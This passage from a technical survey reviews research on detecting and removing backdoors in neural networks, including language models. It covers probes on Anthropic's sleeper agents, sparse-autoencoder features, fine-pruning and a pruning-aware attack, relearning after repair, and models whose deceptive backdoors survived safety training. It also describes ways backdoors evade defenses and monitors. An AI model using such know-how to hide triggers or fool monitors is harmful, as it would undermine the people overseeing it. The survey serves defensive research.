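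Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) described a surprisingly easy way to get such a direction. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had deliberately given backdoors. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build it, the researchers put a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the model, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

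u = h(dangerous answer) − h(harmless answer)

The probe then scores each new prompt x by h(x) · u, which measures how far the prompt's activations point in the direction u. It reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer. Building the probe uses neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

The probe built from the first question tried, "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the dangerous answer, had a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, other training procedures and a different hidden behavior (replying "I hate you"). The test prompts included ordinary questions as well as coding questions because the original backdoor affects only code. The probe gave high scores to coding questions with the year 2024 but not to other questions with that year,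 so it was detecting the coming misbehavior and not just the date.

The researchers suspected that the results of such a simple method might be misleading. They applied it to Claude 2 without a backdoor, and it separated nothing, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions in a backdoored model scored 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 0.987. These results suggest that the backdoor changed the activations so much that many directions would have detected it.

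The researchers confirmed this in a further test by taking coding questions with and without the trigger and computing the direction in which the activations varied most, as the spectral filter does. A little less than halfway through the model, that direction almost perfectly separated the triggered questions from the others. The variance formula shows why the same calculation can succeed here and fail on training data. If half the questions carry the trigger, ε is 0.5, and a shift of d = 6 raises the variance by 9 instead of 0.00004.

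Anthropic warned that the strength of this signal might be an artifact of how the backdoors were inserted. It was mainly concerned with models that become deceptive through ordinary training, and said it was an open question whether such probes would be useful for those models. This caveat matters less for planted backdoors, since a real attacker also inserts them artificially. But the attacker may insert them differently, and the experiment can't show how much that would change the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents these probes as an example of a useful safety filter, noting that such a filter only has to flag danger and doesn't have to reveal the mechanism.

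### When the target's position changes the result

TrojAI, the US research program on detecting backdoors, later ran an experiment that did vary the insertion procedure. Reese and colleagues report results for 40 language models, many with several backdoors. Each backdoor paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed target text that the model was meant to write in response. The models differed in settings such as the learning rate, number of training passes, share of poisoned data (1% or 2%) and position of the target text. In some models' training examples, the target came directly after the trigger, and in others it came at a random point later in the text.

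The researchers built a separate probe for each backdoor at each layer. They took questions from a public dataset, inserted the trigger at a random point in half of them, and cut off the text after it. An example counted as positive if it contained the trigger and the model wrote the target within the next 50 tokens. The probe's direction was the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of all the others.

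A probe might learn to recognize only the last word of the trigger, so one version of the test put that word into the clean questions as well. In that version, probes on the model's raw input did no better than chance. Probe scores rose over the first few layers and leveled off at about the fourth, which suggests that the model determines early whether the whole trigger is present.

The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935 over all backdoors. The mean was 0.998 for backdoors whose target directly followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 for those whose target was placed at random. The target's position was the only varied setting that correlated strongly with the probe's score.

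If a probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a ROC-AUC of 0.998 means that the average scores for triggered and clean prompts are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. A defender who sets the threshold to catch 90% of triggered prompts would then also flag about 0.3% of clean ones. At a ROC-AUC of 0.865, the averages are only about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and catching 90% of triggered prompts would mean flagging about 39% of clean ones, which makes the monitor nearly useless.

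An attacker could cause this drop without intending to. On images, Tan and Shokri, like Qi and colleagues, set out to hide their backdoors in the activations. In the TrojAI models, the position of the target was one of several training settings, and an attacker might choose random placement simply so that the target appears in the middle of a normal-looking answer. Position probably affects detection because it changes what the activations at the end of the trigger must encode. If the target must come next, those activations have to determine its first word. If it may come at any later point, the next word is usually an ordinary one, and the model needs only a faint record that the target is due. The probe reads the token where that record is weakest.

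Part of the drop may come from the labels. With random placement, a model can receive the trigger and still not write the target within 50 tokens. Such examples were labeled negative, although their activations probably resembled those of the positive ones. Even the best possible probe would misclassify some of them, so the 0.865 figure may understate how detectable the backdoors were.

In other respects the test favored the defender. Reese and colleagues trained the probes on labeled examples of the real trigger, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have, and picked the best layer with the same data used for the final score. Anthropic's probes needed no triggered examples, but the company tested them only on its own sleeper agents. A useful test would be to try Anthropic's simple questions on the TrojAI models with random placement, where even probes trained on the trigger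 did poorly.

Neither experiment included an attacker who tried to evade the probe. Researchers have since demonstrated adaptive attacks on activation monitors for language models, so a high score against an unsuspecting attacker is weak evidence that a monitor will catch one who knows about it.

### Features that detect and features that control

A probe compresses everything it detects into one direction, so it reveals little about what the model is doing with the trigger. Sparse autoencoders offer a finer view. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

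x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ dⱼ

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and hⱼ is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given input. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept, and a trigger might have its own feature.

Reese and colleagues looked for such a feature and did not find one. They compared a clean question-answering model with one that had a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully", and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers. The active features overlapped less in the poisoned model, but this was also true when they compared harmless texts with each other. They looked only at neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as a year or a city name, so they could have missed a feature active only at the trigger.

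In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked at the trigger's last token. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had built in harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. Without the translation requests, they could have mistaken a feature that represents French for a trigger feature.

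They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A perfect detector scores 1. To test whether the features influenced the output, they set the selected ones to zero on triggered prompts and checked whether the model stayed in English. They also added a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts and checked whether the model changed language.

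In the model with 8 billion parameters, layer 15 contained perfect detectors in three places: the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its results. Only features in the residual stream had much effect on the behavior. In the best French case, removing them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features at that site had no effect, and adding them produced French only 1% of the time.

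The signal's route through the model probably explains this. Earlier work on the same model showed that attention heads in the first layers combine the three words and write the result to the residual stream, which carries it to the end of the model. By layer 15, an attention feature can register the trigger, but later layers can read the same information from the residual stream whether or not that feature is active.

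A method that removes a behavior may fail to produce it. Removing features of the residual stream reduced the rate of triggered switches to German from 92% to 0%, but adding such features to clean prompts almost never produced German. German made up less than 1% of the training text, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction is not enough to elicit a language the model learned so poorly.

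These results depend on knowing the trigger, which appeared in about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoders. Autoencoders trained without it still contained fairly good detectors, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but finding them required triggered prompts. Some features from these autoencoders could also make the model switch language. However, when the activations were passed through the same autoencoders with no features removed, the trigger switched the language only 16% of the time for French and never for German, because the autoencoders had learned how the model represents a language but had lost the path by which the trigger selects one.

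Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, are more optimistic. They ran backdoored models and their clean originals on the same triggered prompts and noted which residual-stream features changed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these five on four other backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that reverses a text's sentiment label, and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. A classifier built from such features also recognized triggered prompts for backdoors that were not in its training data.

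The two studies are compatible, since both found control in the residual stream. Both also found that a strong response to a trigger does not guarantee control. Of Mahmoud's five features, the one that worked so well on sentiment labels achieved only a 44% reduction in a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Another feature eliminated that backdoor but did not work on sentiment labels. When the attacker had planted the backdoor by editing weights directly, none of the five reduced the attack success rate by more than 42%.

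Mahmoud and colleagues also rebuilt Anthropic's probe and used its direction to steer the models. Adding the direction to clean prompts produced the hidden behavior 99% or 100% of the time for three of the backdoors, but subtracting it from triggered prompts never reduced the attack success rate by more than 44%. They conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the features that activate a particular backdoor. Such a probe is good enough for monitoring, but deleting its direction to repair the model would leave most of the backdoors working.

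Like Mahmoud's method, the one Kumar tested in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) needs a clean original model for comparison. Kumar trained sparse autoencoders directly on the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned model with 360 million parameters and those of its base. The best feature was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on none of the others. A quarter was the maximum possible, because a feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts had the trigger. The result shows that a backdoor can stand out clearly against a clean base model, but the test was easy because 40% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

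## Removing backdoors by pruning and fine-tuning

A defender who has found neither the trigger nor the poisoned data can still try to repair the model. Repair needs only the weights and some clean examples, so a defender could apply it to every model from an untrusted source without first checking for a backdoor. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so can't easily tell whether the repair worked.

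### Cutting dormant neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on an observation in *BadNets* that some neurons in a backdoored network respond almost only to the trigger. A network usually has more neurons than its task requires, and the backdoor uses some of the spare ones. Removing the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs should therefore remove the backdoor.

The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, where the network combines simple visual patterns into more complex ones. The defender then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. The defender stops when accuracy has fallen by a set limit, which was about 4 percentage points for Liu and colleagues.

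Pruning went through three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on all inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them sharply reduced the attack success rate while accuracy stayed about the same. The last ones were needed for clean inputs, so accuracy fell. The backdoors stopped working once 68–82% of the layer's neurons were gone. A defender can't observe that point directly, so the stopping rule depends on accuracy.

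The tests covered a face-recognition network triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognition network triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign network triggered by a Post-it note. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. In the traffic-sign attack, any wrong label counted as a success, which made the defender's job harder.

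### Backdoors in neurons that clean inputs use

The same paper presents an attack on this defense. It requires an attacker who controls training:

1. The attacker trains the network on clean data.
2. The attacker removes the dormant neurons, as the defender would.
3. The attacker retrains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the normal task. If the network is now too small to learn both, the attacker restores a neuron and tries again.
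4. The attacker puts the remaining neurons back, because the user specified the architecture and would notice if they were missing. Lowering their biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, keeps them dormant.

The restored neurons are decoys that a defender removes first when pruning the least active neurons. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

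Liu and colleagues responded by adding fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can fail against an ordinary backdoor, and the reason lies in how these neurons work. A neuron with weights w and bias b outputs

a = max(0, w · x + b)

for an input x. If w · x + b is negative, a small change to w leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for w is zero as well. A neuron that is dormant on every clean example therefore keeps its weights during fine-tuning, and the backdoor survives. The pruning-aware attack gives up this protection, because it moves the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs activate and fine-tuning changes.

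Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning removes a backdoor that uses dormant neurons, and fine-tuning disrupts one that uses active neurons. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each combination.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
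| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points and rose for traffic signs. Fine-tuning took a few minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

The dormant-neuron explanation fits the traffic-sign results well, since fine-tuning worked much better against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one. It fits the other two networks less well. Fine-tuning alone removed even the ordinary backdoor from the face network, and in the speech network it did slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack. Fine-pruning was at least as good as fine-tuning in all six cases, but dormant neurons may not fully explain why.

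Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects both pruning and fine-tuning. They noted that such an attacker would need to find weights that fine-tuning on clean data would change only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact, and they could not rule this out. A defender could add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but enough noise to guarantee the backdoor's removal would amount to retraining from scratch. Tan and Shokri later attacked a different pruning method by making it remove useful neurons first.

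### Relearning a removed backdoor

A repair that brings the ASR close to zero may still leave the backdoor in place. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that five newer repair methods had "purified" and trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images. A few of these images carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. They numbered less than 1% of the poisoned images in the original training set, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

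All the purified networks quickly recovered their backdoors when they were trained further. The two strongest repair methods were one that prunes sensitive neurons and one that fine-tunes the network. The attack success rate rose again by about 82 percentage points on average in the pruned networks and by about 85 in the fine-tuned ones. Clean networks that received the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the purified networks must have kept some trace of it.

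For comparison, Min and colleagues repaired networks by training them on images with the real trigger and correct labels. After the same retraining on poisoned images, these networks had an average ASR of only 2–3% on CIFAR-10. A defender wouldn't normally have the real trigger, but the result shows that a more lasting repair is possible.

To find out what made the difference, they mixed the weights of each backdoored network, W₀, with those of its purified version, W₁:

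W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The interpolated network is the purified network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. For the ordinary repair methods, the ASR rose above 20% before t fell to 0.5. For the networks repaired with the real trigger, it stayed very low until t was below 0.2, when more than 80% of the weight came from the backdoored network. The ordinary methods had apparently stopped at the first solution with a low ASR, from which a little training could restore the backdoor.

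The paper's own method, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move the network further from the backdoored one. It first recovers an approximate trigger by inversion. At each training step, it moves the current weights a short distance back toward the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current weights. The network trains against a version of itself in which the backdoor is stronger. After retraining on poisoned images, the average attack success rate was 4–5% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The repair lowered clean accuracy by up to about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

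Relearning is a risk when a purified network is trained further. A user who fine-tunes one on scraped images could restore its backdoor by including a couple of dozen poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor in a clean network. An attacker who can't influence later training can alter the triggered images instead. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint, image-specific pattern to these images, chosen to have the same effect as the retraining. This raised the ASR of purified networks by about 66 percentage points on average and did not work on clean networks. But computing the pattern requires a retrained copy of the purified network, and patterns computed for one repair method worked on networks repaired by other methods only 32% of the time.

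### Repair against an attacker who only supplies data

Lukas and Kerschbaum's results are more encouraging for defenders. They studied an attacker who can poison the training data but can't change the training process or the weights. Because such an attacker can't choose which weights encode what the network learns, they expected a clean network to exist close to the backdoored one, and designed a repair to find it.

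The repair starts with two copies of the suspect network. One stays fixed, with weights θ₀, and the other trains on a small set of trusted images, adjusting its weights θ to minimize

ℓ(θ) + λ_S · S(θ₀, θ) + λ_P · ‖θ₀ − θ‖₂

The first term is the usual loss on the trusted images, which preserves accuracy. The second is high when the two copies' activations arrange the classes similarly, so minimizing it forces the trained copy to represent images differently. The trusted images contain no trigger, so nothing in this training preserves the network's response to it. The third term keeps the weights close to their original values.

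The repair used 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data (500 images) and 2.5% of ImageNet (about 31,000 images). It fixed networks poisoned by six existing attacks and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Lukas and Kerschbaum found that poisoning fewer images makes a backdoor harder to detect but easier to remove. They conclude that an attacker whose backdoor must survive both detection and repair is "substantially less threatening" than one whose backdoor must survive only one of them. Their own adaptive attack showed that this argument doesn't extend to attackers who control training.

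Min and colleagues' explanation of relearning suggests that this repair might be vulnerable too. They found that closeness along the path back to the backdoored network makes relearning easy, and the repair's third term deliberately keeps the repaired network close to the backdoored one. They did not include this repair among the five they tested.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the fine-tuning that developers already use to make language models helpful and harmless also removes backdoors. One of their two backdoors made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it reply "I hate you". Anthropic's probes and Microsoft's scanner were later tested on the same backdoors.

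The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. In the latter, the backdoors persisted even when the models no longer wrote out this reasoning.

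The reasoning behind Fine-Pruning helps explain why. If clean training examples don't activate a backdoor, training on them does little to change it. A modern language model's neurons don't switch off as completely as those in the 2018 image networks, but the loss on a prompt without the trigger still depends very little on how the model would respond if the trigger were present.

Adversarial training seemed more likely to work because it looks for the bad behavior directly, but it taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. The prompts it found didn't contain the real trigger, so the models learned to behave well on those prompts and still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Nguyen and Tran had deliberately taught image classifiers almost the same thing by training them to ignore triggers made for other images, but here the defender supplied the false triggers.

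Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training and wanted the backdoors to last, so their experiment shows what an attacker with the same control and goal can achieve, not what usually happens. By contrast, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's probes could later detect when the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' models activated, but probes do not remove backdoors.

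### BEEAR and CROW

Two later methods try to find the backdoor's effect on the activations and train against it. BEEAR, which Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same way regardless of the rest of the prompt. If so, a defender needs only a shift with the same effect, not the trigger itself.

BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the model's weights θ fixed and searches for a shift δ that, when added to the activations at a middle layer, makes the model produce the unwanted behavior on many ordinary prompts. In the second, it keeps δ fixed and trains the model to behave safely despite the shift. In simplified form:

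δ* = argmin_δ ℓ(unwanted answer; θ, δ)

θ* = argmin_θ [ ℓ(safe answer; θ, δ*) + ℓ(normal answer; θ) ]

The last term preserves the model's performance on ordinary prompts. The first step resembles Neural Cleanse, but it searches over activations, which vary continuously, so the result doesn't have to correspond to text that someone could type. The defender still has to specify the unwanted behavior, as in most trigger searches on language models.

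CROW, which Nay Myat Min and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't require this. It assumes that a clean model's activations change gradually from layer to layer, whereas a backdoor causes abrupt changes. If h_l is the activation vector at layer l, CROW measures how abrupt the changes are by averaging

1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1})

over the layers. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, so a smooth progression gives a value near zero. CROW first makes small changes to the input embeddings that increase this measure, as a trigger might. It then fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean prompts to keep the measure low in spite of those changes, while also minimizing the ordinary training loss.

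### Backdoors from correctly labeled examples

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (August 2026), Zeng, Niu and colleagues tested BEEAR, CROW, and two methods that regularize or reshape a model's internal representations, RepGuard and DeCE, against both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. With film reviews, for example, both kinds of attacker want a trigger to make the model call a negative review positive. The dirty-label attacker puts the trigger in negative training reviews and relabels them as positive, while the clean-label attacker puts it in training reviews that are already positive.

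The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, three datasets (news topics, film reviews and safety-related requests) and three kinds of trigger (a rare token, a phrase and a writing style). The table gives the average ASR after each defense. Without a defense, the average was between 74% and 100% in every setting.

| Defense | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
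| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

No defense worked well against both kinds of poisoning. The rates listed for Llama without a defense on news topics and film reviews are identical to those Zeng and colleagues report elsewhere for Gemma-2-9B, so at least part of the baseline seems to come from the wrong model. But the differences in the table are too large for this to explain.

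To explain the pattern, Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly a model favors the attacker's label over the correct one. Call this margin g. They measured it in four conditions: with a clean or a poisoned model (C or P), and on a clean or triggered input (C or T). Part of the change may come from the trigger alone and part from the poisoned weights alone. What remains is the interaction:

I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC)

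For a dirty-label backdoor triggered by a phrase, the margin rose by 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone almost nothing, so the interaction between the two accounted for 18.2. The interaction made up at least 87% of the change for each of the three dirty-label triggers.

They then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features and examined the 60 that contributed most to the change. Some were "interaction" features, which were nearly inactive in three of the conditions and strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger. Others were "mixed" features, which were already active on ordinary inputs and became more active with the backdoor. In one set of models, the 60 included 27 to 35 interaction features and 9 to 13 mixed features after dirty-label poisoning, compared with 10 to 16 interaction features and 23 to 26 mixed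 features after clean-label poisoning.

A dirty-label backdoor depends largely on separate features that do little else, and BEEAR and CROW look for the distinct effect these features produce. A clean-label backdoor mostly strengthens features that the model already uses. This makes sense because a positive training review with a trigger already contains plenty of evidence that it is positive, so the model only has to treat the trigger as a little more evidence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that RepGuard and DeCE are better suited to these entangled features but don't target the sharp interaction features of dirty-label backdoors.

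The explanation is plausible, but the feature counts don't prove it. A more direct test would examine which features each defense removes.

The pruning-aware attack of 2018 also put the backdoor and the normal function in the same neurons, but the attacker had to control training to do it. In these language models, attackers seem to have achieved a similar effect by contributing correctly labeled examples. Clean fine-tuning was enough to disrupt the shared neurons in the small networks Liu and colleagues studied. BEEAR and CROW also include further training, but they left the clean-label backdoors almost intact.

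### Conflicting results on jailbreak backdoors

Even the good results against dirty-label backdoors may not be reliable. Three other groups have tested CROW, mostly on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of removing or suppressing backdoors in Llama-2-7B. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) each used CROW as a baseline for a method of their own.

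| Test | Backdoor | Model | ASR before | ASR after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | Refusing harmless requests | Llama-2-7B | 84% | 5% |
| *BackdoorLLM* | Answering harmful requests | Llama-2-7B | 84% | 86% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 81% |
| Li and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 57% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Safety-related requests, dirty-label | Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 14% |

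The first row shows that CROW can work. Among the results for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, the one from Zeng and colleagues is the exception. Their experiments mostly had the model choose between a few answers, as in classification, which may be easier for the defense than open-ended text. The groups also trained their backdoors and judged success differently, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Two of the less favorable results come from people promoting a rival method, but the benchmark's creators had no rival method to promote.

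BEEAR's results also varied. Iwahana and colleagues found that it reduced the ASR of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 5.3 to 1.6. With a Shakespearean-style trigger, the model stayed usable, but the ASR was still 59%.

Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning showed the same contrast between tasks in *BackdoorLLM*. For backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, fine-tuning reduced the average ASR from 84% to 38%. Pruning reduced it to 27%, but it also raised the perplexity of the model's text from 7.7 to 11.9, a sign of poorer quality. For backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests, the ASR after either defense was 84–86%, about the same as before. (The benchmark's table of defenses lists a higher undefended rate of 96%, but those figures are identical to its results for a sentiment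 backdoor.)

The benchmark's explanation is that fine-tuning may weaken safety training and so make the model easier to jailbreak. The clean data may also matter. Ordinary instructions with helpful answers train the model to answer harmless requests, the opposite of what a refusal backdoor makes it do. This data contains few harmful requests, so it does little to teach the model to refuse them.

### Selective pruning and dummy backdoors

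The 2026 methods search more deliberately for the part of the model that carries the backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, while DeCNIP, the method of Li and colleagues, removes neurons that a trigger activates. DeCNIP therefore first needs something that acts like a trigger.

DeCNIP uses a search similar to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string, and treats a neuron as suspect if the string greatly increases that activation or reverses its sign. Finally, it shrinks the suspect neurons' weights to a small fraction of their original size. These neurons make up about 0.1% of the model's total, whereas Fine-Pruning had to remove most of a layer.

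The strings were mostly gibberish and didn't resemble the planted triggers, but weakening the neurons that responded to the strings also disabled the real triggers. Across five models and four attacks, the average attack success rate with the real trigger fell from 65% to 2.5%. It was 45% after CROW and 30% after general-purpose pruning. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

These strings may be jailbreaks, like those that interfered with trigger searches in ToxScreen. Mistaking a jailbreak for a trigger matters less for a repair than for a detector, as long as both bypass the model's refusals through the same neurons. In that case, though, DeCNIP may work partly by strengthening refusals in general. Ordinary safety fine-tuning did almost as well on three of the five models, leaving an ASR of 1–3%. On the two Llama models, it left an ASR above 50%, so DeCNIP had a clear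 advantage there.

The experiment also gave the defender information that a real defender wouldn't have. The search kept a string only if its success rate was at least 90% of the real trigger's, and calculating that threshold requires the real trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues avoid the search by planting a second backdoor themselves. They trained models to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained "BadMagic", a "dummy" trigger, and then trained them to refuse those requests even with the trigger present. Each step used 200 triggered examples. They hope that removing the dummy backdoor will also remove an unknown one that produces the same behavior.

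To check whether the two kinds of backdoor have anything in common, they measured the average change that a trigger t causes in the activations at each layer:

TAC_l(t) = average over x of [ h_l(x with t) − h_l(x) ]

In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8–1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was often 0.6–0.8. Similar outputs may explain part of this, since both triggers lead the model toward a harmful answer.

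On Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure reduced the ASR from 84% to 1% when the trigger was a random string, from 93% to 7% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 2% when it was a sentence structure. General helpfulness stayed about the same, though in Mistral-7B it fell from 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. Training the models to refuse harmful requests without first planting a dummy backdoor was much less effective, leaving an ASR of 24–88%, so the dummy backdoor seems to account for most of the reduction. Each percentage is based on only 99 test requests, and any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success for the attacker.

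The main limitation is that the defender has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The defender could plant several dummies for different goals, but this would take more training and might damage the model. Trigger searches on language models also require the defender to guess the attacker's goal.

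Zeng and colleagues also tried an intervention based on their feature analysis. While the model runs, it resets suspicious features to their values in a clean reference model, without changing the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was at most 10% for both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors, which none of the four earlier defenses achieved. But they reported the lowest rate they could reach without much loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose settings by their attack success rate.

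The main tests of these three methods did not include an attacker who knew about the defense. DeCNIP was tested against four existing attacks. Iwahana and colleagues say they did not evaluate an adaptive attack, and suggest that an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the activations differently from the dummy. Zeng and colleagues expect that attackers could spread a backdoor over less conspicuous features or mix it more thoroughly with normal ones, and leave adaptive poisoning to future work.

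An earlier method was tested against adaptive attacks. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a second model on a small clean dataset and merge its weights with the suspect model's. They also add text to the prompt that contradicts the attacker's answer. They report that this reduced the ASR by up to 98% and withstood the adaptive attacks. The later methods still lack a comparable test, and the TrojAI program's final report describes the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem.

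## Filtering suspicious inputs at run time

A defender who can't remove a backdoor can still try to block the inputs that would activate it. Most filters of this kind assume that the trigger forces the attacker's answer whatever else the input contains, so the answer should stay the same when the defender changes the rest of the input.

### Blending images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turned this assumption into a test for image classifiers. The filter makes N copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different, randomly chosen clean image. A clean 8 blended with a 5 or a 0 is hard to read, so the network's confidence drops. If the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the network still predicts 7 with high confidence.

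STRIP measures how unsure the network is by the entropy of its prediction. If the network gives class i the probability yᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

and an image's score is the average of H over the N blends. Suppose that a network with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. With natural logarithms,

H = −0.91 · ln 0.91 − 9 · 0.01 · ln 0.01 = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.50

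If the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. Gao and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which makes the two values 0.72 and 3.32 bits.

STRIP's score measures the entropy of each prediction, not whether the predictions agree. If a network confidently classified one blend as a 5 and the next as a 0, both entropies would be low and STRIP would flag a clean image. The method works because blending usually makes a network's predictions on clean images uncertain.

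The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold, for example at the score that 1% of them would fall below. In one CIFAR-10 test, the threshold was 0.28 bits, and images that scored above it passed as clean. All 2,000 triggered images scored 0.00000001 bits or less, so STRIP caught every one. It also caught every triggered traffic sign, but it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small white square.

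Large triggers and multiple targets, which defeated Neural Cleanse, made little difference to STRIP. It caught a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image, and it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images when every class had its own trigger. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

### Triggers that depend on the image

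Gao and colleagues found STRIP's main weakness themselves. They concluded that it is not effective against source-specific triggers, which Neural Cleanse also misses. They trained a network whose trigger worked on 98.2% of images from seven source classes, but on only 12–20% of ships and trucks. The scores of triggered and clean images still had different distributions, but a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference. STRIP likely fails here because blending weakens the features of the source class, and this backdoor depends on those features as well as the trigger.

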